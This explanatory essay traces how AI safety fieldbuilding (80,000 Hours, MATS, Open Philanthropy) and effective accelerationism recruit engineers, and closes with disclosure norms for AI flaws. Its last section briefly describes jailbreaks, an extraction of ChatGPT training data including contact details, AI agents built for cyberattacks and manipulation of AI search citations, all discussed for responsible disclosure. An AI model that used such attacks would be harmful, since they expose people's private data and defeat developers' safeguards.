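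80,000 Hours has narrowed its advice over time. In 2025 it shifted its strategy towards AI, a move it described as "taking a bet". In July 2026, its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would no longer carry mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. The board's manager thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years. The board kept junior jobs in those fields, partly in the hope that people who took them would develop skills they could later use in AI work.

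80,000 Hours also reported that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, while 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. But people who wanted other kinds of work may have stopped visiting once the organisation changed direction.

Conor Barnes, the board's manager, has said that applicants with excellent credentials still get turned down because the jobs often need an unusual set of skills and "high context", meaning familiarity with the debates in EA or AI safety. People gain that familiarity through years on a forum or in a student group, so these early steps help them get hired later. They aren't the only way in, though. In a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half of the people hired for the jobs its headhunters work on had never been in its database.

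Someone who is not ready for such a job may apply for a grant to pay for a few months of independent study or research. The applicant has to persuade a funder that the project is promising, and learns what the funder finds promising by doing so. Grants can also support careers that a university would not. A computer science professor told Apolline Taillandier that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that doing so would mean losing the funding that supported the professor's students. One MATS alumnus, however, found living on short-term grants too stressful to continue.

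*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces how the movement's largest funder came to back this work. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's research institute. He agreed with many of its views, but he knew little about AI, and few people who should have known more than he did were endorsing the institute. Open Philanthropy, the foundation he went on to lead, reversed this decision in 2015, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped change his mind. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or the staff of Yudkowsky's institute.

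In 2011 Karnofsky counted the lack of outside endorsement against the institute. He later gave it much less weight because he thought the outsiders were not experts on this question either. He may have been right, since few academics had studied the risk. But the change also made it harder for an academic to persuade the funder that its views were mistaken.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. MATS also named it first when thanking the donors it needed to run its next programmes. An applicant rejected by one of these organisations can try another, but the second may have the same idea of who is promising.

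### Fellowships

MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. For summer 2026, it offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, along with housing, meals and travel. Its mentors come from frontier labs, government institutes and non-profits. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months.

About 2,200 people applied for that summer and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in eighteen. According to an analysis of the process by MATS, a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short, and language models then scored those who remained. For experimental research, the formula was:

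score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical mark came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. The scoring multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience closely matched the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with 80 on every part would score 80 overall with closely matching experience, but 64 with distant experience. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

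This filter favours people who already do similar research, so a good engineer who has never worked on these problems starts at a disadvantage. A self-taught programmer can still get in without a doctorate, and only 20% of respondents to the programme's 2024 alumni survey had one. The formula has no separate mark for believing that AI is dangerous. But applicants describe their motivation at the start, and people who doubt the danger are less likely to apply.

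Fellows learn research skills, and they also describe learning how the community thinks. In the 2024 survey, 82% said their fellow participants were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One wrote that the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another learned about the field by "osmosis", partly through talking to people at parties. A third fellow doubted they would be as committed to a career in AI safety without the community they had found. These are fairly direct reports of socialisation, though they come from people who had chosen to apply. The programme also put some people off. One alumnus came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved.

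The best-known figures on what alumni do afterwards come from that survey. Its 72 respondents made up 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, so about 85 people did not answer. Of those who did, 49% worked or interned on AI alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%, or five people. It later removed two who had not finished the programme within the period the report covered, and two who had answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind the other statistics. That left one person out of 72. Including the two late answers would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would mislead, because several other alumni had also answered late and the new figure would add only those in capabilities work.

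The correction is reasonable, but the numbers are so small that one or two people change the result. Two of the three people described jobs at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a company builds a model's basic abilities, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally chose "alignment/control", so the 1.4% measures the kind of work people said they did, not how many had joined companies that build frontier models.

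MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from recent groups. MATS warns that respondents are disproportionately engaged and successful. Its analysis puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, depending on the group, but its table shows 83–100%. The table also classes most of the same people as working at a frontier lab, so the employer figures are hard to trust. MATS gives no separate figure for capabilities work. When asked how the programme had helped, respondents mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times.

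By early 2026, MATS was advertising that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows in four years. This is close to the 2024 figure of 78%, but MATS gave no response rate in the advertisement, and the category now includes security. In all three sets of figures, most of the alumni whom MATS can trace stay in the field. The figures cannot show whether the share working on AI capabilities has risen or fallen since 2024.

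They also don't show how many would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% thought it at least possible that they would never have published their research without the programme, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. MATS could find out more by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed a place, since it already has their scores and the mentors' rankings.

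### A community that trains its own experts

MATS fellows published their research most often as LessWrong posts, so their work became reading for people just entering the field. In *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argue that such connections hold the field together. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to the center's notice for a talk on the research, the community's members remain influential in debates about AI because they are spread across industry, academia and policy organisations.

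Later researchers describe the work as an ethnography. Ahmed and her colleagues examined how the community operates in four settings:

- web forums and career advice, which draw people in and direct them to jobs
- forecasting, in which members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions, which offer money for work on questions the community considers important

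Forecasts, prizes and funding can strengthen one another's effects. A forecast that powerful AI is five years away makes changing careers seem urgent, as it did for the managers of the 80,000 Hours job board. The new recruits write papers and forum posts, which later forecasters and prize judges read. Prizes attract more newcomers and show them which questions count. Funding speeds up this process, and in 2022 much of it came from the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange went bankrupt.

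*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study in warning that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation risks becoming an intellectual monoculture, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. That seems sensible, but Ahmed and her colleagues studied only this one community in depth. Academic machine learning also has mentors, prizes, jargon and papers that cite one another. Someone would need to study an ordinary research field in the same way to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed.

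Taillandier and colleagues found more disagreement inside the movement. Their work on AI safety draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, held between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area and three English cities, and on 15 later interviews. They argue that effective altruists claim authority through their own rankings and estimates, and often contest the judgement of established experts. One interviewee said of the movement's leading advocates that "everybody is self-taught". The interviewee thought critics were right to object to this, but believed that members had largely made up for it.

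Many interviewees doubted their own numbers. One called the huge expected values assigned to the far future "magic numbers". A researcher at Open Philanthropy described a gap between the movement's leaders, who had moved towards existential risk, and the rest of the community. Evidently, not all members fully accept the argument for AI safety. But the disagreement may matter less to a newcomer looking for work, because the leaders who favour AI safety also influence most of the grants and career advice.

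### Should they work at the labs?

The last step has caused the longest argument: effective altruists who fear powerful AI have often gone to work for the companies building it, and 80,000 Hours has helped them find the jobs. Its main argument is that safety researchers inside a lab have access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would elsewhere. It also argues that security staff can stop criminals or rival states from stealing a dangerous model, and that a responsible company at the frontier could set an example for others, test for danger and warn the world if it found any.

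The job board used to list some lab roles outside safety as well. In February 2024 a staff member explained that it did so because these roles could be the best career step for some readers. That spring, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support. The company had reportedly failed to give their team the 20% of computing power it had publicly promised. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it.

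*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 3 July 2024) called on the organisation to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need a firm plan and a strong will, which a job board could not select for. Raemon also argued that listing the jobs gave free help to a company that had exploited the community's trust, and opposed listing Anthropic jobs too, though with less confidence.

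Barnes replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he thought the job board existed to help people find useful work, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work. He argued that even if the company were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

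Raemon answered that a company can call almost any job "alignment", and guessed with 60% confidence that one of the listed roles was mostly capabilities work under a safety label. Barnes said he would reconsider listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to put less weight on safety. He kept the listings and rewrote the accompanying notes. He acted more quickly after reading news about the funding platform Manifund, taking down its openings without an announcement.

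Other people in the discussion questioned whether the listings did anything. One argued that anyone qualified for a safety job at OpenAI had surely heard of the company, so listing its jobs mainly signaled approval. Another suggested asking the board's visitors whether they took a listing as an endorsement, which would have been an easy way to settle part of the dispute. This person said they would drop most of their objection if fewer than 10% of visitors saw it that way.

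The claim about access is the strongest part of the case for joining. Even an EA Forum writer who tells every software engineer to stay away credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research. The writer objects that companies also use such research to improve their products. Training models on human feedback, for example, began as alignment work and then helped make chatbots marketable. 80,000 Hours concedes that this method arguably sped up the whole field but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though neither side has measured the net effect.

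There is less support for the idea that insiders can change a company's decisions. OpenAI's safety team had senior leaders and a public promise of resources but still did not get what it needed. 80,000 Hours itself advises against taking a job mainly to influence the company's culture. Its newer page, *What should you do next?*, invites frontier-lab employees to seek advice on using their leverage and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two examples concern work done after leaving OpenAI, by Jade Leung at the UK's AI Security Institute and by Daniel Kokotajlo as a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast.

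People who oppose joining AI labs say the movement supplies the labs with talent they would otherwise lack. A common reply is that someone else would take the job, probably someone less worried about safety. 80,000 Hours doubts this, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of good people, and the person they choose is probably better at the work than the next candidate. That reasoning strengthens both the case for taking a safety job, where a better researcher does more good, and the case against taking a job that speeds up AI, where a better engineer does more harm.

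Some of the harm may fall on other institutions. One commenter on the EA Forum argued that advice of this kind had made it seem acceptable for ethically motivated people to join the companies when they might otherwise have accepted low academic pay, and that this had left universities less able to criticise the companies or advise governments independently. The commenter gave no figures, and high salaries would have drawn many of these people away anyway.

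The effect on a company's respectability is harder to assess. A safety team full of people known to worry about extinction can make a company look careful, even if its managers ignore them. It may also reassure potential recruits who ask friends at the company what it is like. 80,000 Hours says most employees will answer honestly, but warns that the company selected them for their belief in its decisions. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

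Its current guidance still calls the choice "complicated". Its warning against speeding up AI covers most lab jobs, including those in product, marketing and fundraising, unless readers greatly trust the company's leadership. That is much closer to the critics' position than its view in early 2024 was, although the page still links to a list of openings at frontier companies. It also warns that some companies encourage applicants for safety roles to try out for other work.

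Those who do join should keep some savings and have friends whose incomes do not depend on the company. 80,000 Hours particularly recommends staying in close contact with other people who worry about AI risk. Livermore's security checks discouraged its scientists from having such friends, but AI researchers can spend time outside work with people who think their company should not exist.

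## How does effective accelerationism turn speed into a virtue?

Effective altruists often start worrying about AI before they work on it, but the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) were already machine-learning engineers at big technology companies. They thought the culture around them made people like them ashamed of their jobs. They offered an argument that building quickly is good and a label for people who agreed, but had no fellowships or career advisers.

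### From late-night talk to a manifesto

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, dates the idea to 2021, when he was doing secret work at Google's experimental laboratory, X. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation, he recalls feeling isolated because he could not talk much even to colleagues. He began joining audio rooms on Twitter at about three in the morning, with perhaps five to twenty people. The group eventually posted some notes on Substack.

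The label reached a wider audience in May 2022 and puzzled many people. The New Atlantis quotes the political scientist Samo Burja complaining that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword". A user called Swarthy wrote the original post, and Verdon and his co-founder bayeslord followed it with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. Verdon was then starting Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware using ideas from thermodynamics, and he wanted to see whether he could apply the same ideas to civilisation.

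The founders give different accounts of how much they planned. In their 2023 conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed by diyhpl.us, Verdon described e/acc as a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", a culture designed to spread. Bayeslord said they found the method by accident. They were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they posted bare principles, which gave critics less to attack.

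Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in dozens of AI companies, gave these ideas a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) endorsed accelerationism and listed the Beff Jezos and bayeslord accounts first among his "patron saints". He also described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". This put AI safety researchers and AI ethics critics, who seldom work together, on the same list of enemies, although Andreessen said the enemies were bad ideas and not bad people.

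Fortune (2023) reports that few people knew who ran the Beff Jezos account until Forbes named Verdon in December 2023. The effective accelerationism label was already spreading beyond the technology industry, and Citation Needed connects that spread with the crisis on OpenAI's board the month before.

### Does the argument hold?

The founders' case begins with physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they cite the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself when energy flows through it. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. In their account, life is one product of this tendency and intelligence a later one.

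They derive the claim from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together three separate results. The one that produces an exponential compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy produced and k is Boltzmann's constant. The equation explains why eggs break and do not reassemble themselves. It does not rank different futures. To compare the chances of moving from state A to state B or to state C, one also needs to know how readily each change reverses:

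rate(A→B) / rate(A→C) = [rate(B→A) / rate(C→A)] × e^((ΔS_B − ΔS_C)/k)

The term in square brackets can outweigh the exponential. A log in a shed would produce far more entropy by burning than by drying out, but it dries out and may lie there for decades because nothing sets it alight. So the physics does not show that the universe tends toward whichever future uses the most energy. Nor would such a tendency favour intelligence in particular, since a forest fire also turns free energy into entropy very quickly.

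The founders then argue that markets are a form of intelligence, because they direct resources to organisations that make good use of them. They support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half the firms in an industry stay the same size each year and the other half triple. The average growth factor is 2. A year later the tripling firms account for three-quarters of the industry, and the average has risen to 2.5. If every firm had doubled, the average would have stayed at 2. On this view, regulators who make firms behave alike would slow improvement.

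Much of this is true. Andreessen adds Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it. But Fisher's theorem describes growth regardless of its cause. The tripling firms might sell a better vaccine or a more addictive game, and people harmed by a product they don't buy have no say in whether its maker grows.

Experimenting also works best when a failure is small enough for others to learn from. Suppose ten labs each run an independent 1% risk of a disaster that would harm everyone. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a hundred labs, it is about 63%. More labs will find good ideas sooner, but they will also cause a disaster sooner if one is possible. Verdon accepts that variety brings "more potential for downside" but thinks the gains justify it. Much of his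 disagreement with AI safety researchers is about whether AI can fail in a way that nobody can correct.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what tends to happen to what people ought to do. The founders want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping the process along. A reader replied to their post with a story about a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may describe the nitrogen cycle correctly and still give terrible advice. If acceleration is inevitable, it also doesn't need anyone's help, and if people can stop it, the founders need some other reason why they shouldn't. Regulators and effective altruists are products of the universe too, so physics cannot show that they are acting against its will.

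Andreessen's version avoids some of these problems because he argues mainly from human welfare. He says that growth has lifted people out of poverty and that the combined machinery of technology and markets "serves us". The founders, by contrast, declare no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move into other materials. This most alarmed Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, who told Roose, in *The Automation Race*, that e/acc was "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Two engineers can therefore use the same label and disagree about whether humans should remain in charge or even continue to exist.

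Andreessen also calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else. Mother Jones reports that the Beff Jezos account went further, calling giving to charity "a waste" compared with investing in start-ups. The magazine objected that tools for reducing problems such as maternal mortality already exist. The 2% figure describes how the gains from innovation in general are divided, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular product will produce a gain.

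### The case against caution

The movement's practical complaints still matter, because delay can kill people. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, and its developers postpone the release for a week to investigate a doubtful safety test. About 190 people would die whom the model would have helped save. If the test concerns an accident that would kill a million people, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that accident by more than about 1 in 5,200. An engineer who thinks the risk is far smaller has a serious moral reason to release the model. These numbers are invented, but any real decision to wait involves a similar comparison, and people who recommend caution do not always make it.

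Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls it a form of murder when people die because an AI that would have saved them was never built. By that standard, deaths caused by releasing an AI too hastily would also be murder.

The founders' other main fear is that safety rules will concentrate power. They objected to proposals to license model training and restrict access to the chips used for it. Bayeslord traced the worry to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he summarised as a call for global surveillance and world government. Bostrom's argument was more conditional. He asked what it would take to survive if some future technology made mass destruction easy. Still, licensing could concentrate power, because large companies cope with it more easily than small ones. Bayeslord also argued that keeping strong models private widens the gap between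 the capabilities of the few who have them and the defences of everyone else, while spreading them gradually gives society time to adapt.

Verdon thought the industry needed an opposition. In *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), diyhpl.us' transcript of his conversation with the musician Grimes, he said that people who feared AI already controlled "the minds of executives" at the largest companies, while he and his friends were nobodies who used pseudonyms because their employers' public relations departments would have censored their real opinions. Many engineers at such companies quite plausibly kept optimistic views to themselves. But the executives were hardly paralysed, since OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after the date on that transcript.

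Grimes had noticed pressure in the other direction. At parties, people were making "extensive apologies" before suggesting more research into how models work. This is second-hand evidence about one social scene, but such pressure could keep an engineer quiet about a doubtful test. Both accounts may be accurate, since a view that dominates a company's official statements can still be embarrassing to express at a party.

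### How e/acc recruits builders

Verdon told Grimes that some of his friends had become depressed because "the whole system" told them they were bad people who earned too much for harming the world. He wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Effective accelerationism gave its members moral credit for work they were already doing. An engineer did not have to change jobs, donate money or read hundreds of forum posts to earn it.

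Verdon said e/acc began as a revolt by talented engineers crushed by bureaucracy, and he told listeners who wanted to do more that they could quit and build a company. He later said he had coached a couple of young entrepreneurs in this way and wanted a movement to do the same on a larger scale, which he called giving people "permission" to act.

People could join effective accelerationism by adding five characters, "e/acc", to an online profile. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who described such labels as "pronouns for tech people". Jokes spread the message to people who would never have read an essay on thermodynamics. Verdon said openly that posts needed "high memetic fitness" to survive the platform's algorithm, and that nuance belonged in longer audio conversations. Unknown engineers could also join the same audio conversations as Andreessen.

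By late 2023 the movement was meeting in person at hackathons and parties. On a Monday night in November, a few hours after an OpenAI developer event, hundreds of people filled a three-storey nightclub in San Francisco for a party called "Keep AI Open". Roose describes a mostly young, mostly male crowd dancing to a set by Grimes under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". Grimes had asked the founders in March to go a little easier on Eliezer Yudkowsky, so her presence suggests that the scene's boundaries were fairly loose.

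Support from investors also made the label attractive. Besides Andreessen, Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, signalled his support. A founder looking for money could see that influential people in the business liked e/acc, and might adopt the label without thinking much about the movement's ideas about the universe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked to the Beff Jezos account that "you cannot out-accelerate me", but the joke didn't commit him to anything and may not have been an endorsement.

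E/acc seems to have attracted people who already agreed with it more than it converted people. Bayeslord said the founders had put a name to a "latent belief structure" that many people shared. A writer on the site Turing Church looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He had been discussing space expansion and mind uploading for years on the mailing lists of the Extropians, an earlier techno-optimist group. But founders like to believe that many people already shared their views, and nobody appears to have questioned followers before and after they joined.

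Grimes warned the founders that their mocking posts were frightening people into lobbying for regulation, and said she had begged one lobbyist not to. The columnist Ezra Klein similarly called the wider outlook "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", arguing that its contempt for most of society would turn voters against growth.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered optimistic builders another position in his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it by even a decade would do terrible harm. But he regarded AI as an exception because he saw it as a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might even cause their extinction.

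Buterin also feared concentrated power, whether companies or governments held it. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes him at length. In one passage, he observes that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar tools could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Dictators have always needed soldiers who were willing to obey, but a dictator with a robot army could get angry online and invade a neighbour within an hour.

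Buterin called his answer "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He argued that builders should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and be wary of those that do the opposite. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and, in his view, helped it to govern itself freely. Unlike e/acc, d/acc gives an engineer a reason to choose one project over another, because it judges speed by what the project does.

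The physicist Michael Nielsen liked Buterin's essay but pointed out that Buterin does not specify what should change in the market, even though he says that maximising profit will not produce the right technologies by itself. Safety is often a public good, which companies undersupply because they cannot charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen also noted that progress has sometimes meant giving up a technology, as with asbestos and lead in petrol. AI safety researchers further object that defences usually improve after an attack or an accident has exposed a weakness, which is too late if the first accident kills everyone.

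Buterin later moved further from e/acc. In January 2025 he proposed legal liability for people who develop, deploy or use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware that could cut available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). Verdon had said a year earlier that government controls inside chips would be "really awful". Both men dislike central control, but Buterin was prepared to accept some in an emergency.

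### What changed in practice

The clearest practical result of this dispute may be a start-up programme under the rival label. The "def/acc" programme at the company-builder Entrepreneur First invited people to found companies around defensive technology, and 80,000 Hours promoted it alongside its interview with Buterin. Those founders may have wanted to work on such problems anyway, but the programme gave them a specific next step.

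For e/acc itself, it is difficult to tell whether the movement shapes people's decisions or only how they present themselves. Verdon left Google and started a hardware company, as he urges others to do. However, he was already founding Extropic when he helped write the principles, so the movement did not cause that decision. The young entrepreneurs he coached are more likely examples of its influence, but he is the only source for what they gained.

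European founders who took up the label drew very different conclusions from it. In *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, Smith (2023) interviewed Arturo de Pablo, who was building an AI start-up in Madrid. De Pablo summed up the idea as "Don't think about regulation, don't think about safety", reasoning that builders would work out how to control the models later. Erik Kannike, of the Estonian defence company SensusQ, was promoting a version called "eu/acc". He took data privacy seriously and thought the EU's AI Act gave companies useful clarity on how to behave, whereas de Pablo called such regulation "complete nonsense". Their shared support for acceleration is therefore weak evidence of how either company tests its products.

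Nous Research, a developer group known for its Hermes open models, provides an example closer to a documented product decision. The group, which has called itself "the AI accelerator company", described Hermes 3 as "neutrally-aligned" in its 2024 technical report and contrasted it with commercial models that refuse some instructions on moral grounds. It preferred to let developers who build products on the model set such limits. This choice affects safety and fits e/acc's hostility to central control. But hobbyists were already removing refusals from open models in 2023, sometimes just to write fiction, so the group might well have made the same choice without accelerationist language.

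None of these cases involves a frontier lab cancelling a safety test because its staff had adopted e/acc. Evidence of that would have to come from inside a company, such as a message in which an engineer drops an objection to avoid looking like a "decel". Competition and investors' expectations already push labs to move quickly, so a small additional push from a movement is hard to detect.

### The label fades

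Accelerationists also sought political influence, with mixed results. Officials in Washington were already warning about the movement in 2023, according to Roose, and its followers took this as a compliment. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that accelerationists helped to elect a president who then worked against their cause. The founders' old joke mocking EA has lasted better than their ideas about physics, since "effective altruist" became a political insult.

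By 2026 people on X rarely mentioned e/acc, and some observers considered it dead. One likely reason is that the label no longer set anyone apart. An engineer who said in 2022 that AI would transform civilisation was taking a position, but four years later most of the industry took that for granted and was arguing instead about jobs, energy use and who controls the models. Some followers had also wanted little more than a technology industry free to build, and they lost interest as that demand gained support in government.

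The ideas have outlasted the label, particularly among investors. On 1 January 2026 Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders defend the manifesto. Later that year the firm's cryptocurrency arm, a16z crypto, brought Verdon and Buterin together for *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. They spent more than an hour and a half discussing thermodynamics, open hardware and whether anyone should slow AI down. Verdon, who was still running Extropic, argued for moving as fast as possible, while Buterin argued for taking more care over where the technology was going.

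## Who taught AI engineers what to publish and what to hold back?

Engineers who take no side between Verdon and Buterin still have to decide what to do with their own results. A team may train a model that strangers could misuse, or a researcher may discover how to make other people's models misbehave. AI builders have inherited three rules for such cases. Computer security researchers report a flaw to the manufacturer before telling the public. Rationalists and effective altruists ask whether the information is safe to spread at all. Open-source programmers publish their work and hold users responsible for what they do with it.

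### Security researchers settle on a deadline

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a software flaw could report it privately to CERT, which told the manufacturer and published a warning once a fix was ready. Many researchers grew to resent this arrangement. Manufacturers had little reason to pay to fix a flaw their customers had never heard of, so a report could sit for months while attackers looked for the same flaw.

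From 1993, security researchers practised "full disclosure" on a mailing list called Bugtraq, posting flaws in detail, often with working code to exploit them. Publicity pushed manufacturers to act and let the people who ran the computers protect themselves, but it also helped attackers. In October 2001, after Code Red and other worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Scott Culp of the company's security response centre called the practice "information anarchy". His opponents replied that Microsoft had written the faulty software and was blaming the people who pointed out its flaws.

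Each side had some reason to distrust the other. Companies saved money by delaying repairs, while researchers could earn a reputation by publishing flaws and putting the companies' customers at risk. A fixed deadline dealt with both problems. The researcher reports the flaw privately, then publishes it on a set date whether or not the company has repaired it. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, but the best-known limit is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a research team that Google founded in 2014. Project Zero later added 30 days for users to install a fix before it publishes the technical details. It gives companies only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

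The norm spread without a law, partly because opponents could now argue about the number of days instead of whether secrecy was right. Google said in 2019 that manufacturers had met the deadline for fixing about 96% of the flaws Project Zero reported. But Google is powerful, and a lone researcher who sets the same deadline may face legal threats.

AI researchers have borrowed this procedure almost unchanged for some flaws. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues got ChatGPT to output parts of its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. AI companies also pay outsiders for reports of flaws, as software companies do. OpenAI's scheme at first excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce what its developer has forbidden, but in 2024 Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks that worked across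 many subjects. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, legal protection for testers who act in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every affected developer. Such a centre would be useful because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

Computer security's practice of reporting flaws so they can be fixed is harder to apply to AI. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) warned that some dangerous findings might have no "patches". A developer can block the exact wording of a jailbreak and still miss the next variant. For other findings, such as a cheaper way to write convincing fake news, there is no manufacturer to notify. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem, so it achieves little when nobody can.

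Researchers who study cyberattacks by AI seem to acknowledge the risk of misuse more often than they act to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of them, the researchers acknowledged that other people could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a countermeasure, or 33% if general advice to defenders counts. Researchers released no code for 43% of the papers and did not give security as the reason, so it is unclear how much of this was caution and how much was ordinary reluctance to share.

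Some researchers now publish only part of a finding. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how public posts affect which sources AI search engines cite, information a manipulator could exploit. It reports the measurements but withholds the templates used to generate content. It argues that companies already sell such manipulation, that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do, and that nobody could judge how serious the problem is without them. Readers can check whether companies sell this manipulation. Almost any researcher could claim that the world needs their measurements, so that claim is less helpful as a test of whether to publish.

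### Information that might be too dangerous to share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for a more cautious norm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can be hazardous too, because a skilled person who learns only that a fission bomb is possible may be able to work out the details. Even discussing public facts can direct an attacker's attention to the most useful ones. An AI lab that keeps a model's weights private protects the data, but it may still give competitors the idea by announcing what the model can do.

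Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, since the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harm. He also warned that clumsy suppression attracts interest, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Insiders have often used secrecy to protect their own power, so he thought outsiders were right to be sceptical of it. But he argued that after the atomic bomb, scientists could no longer assume that nothing very bad would come of basic research.

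In *What are information hazards?*, the research group Convergence Analysis welcomed the fact that many effective altruists and rationalists seemed to know the term "information hazard", but also set out to dispel misconceptions.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the idea unusually strictly. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

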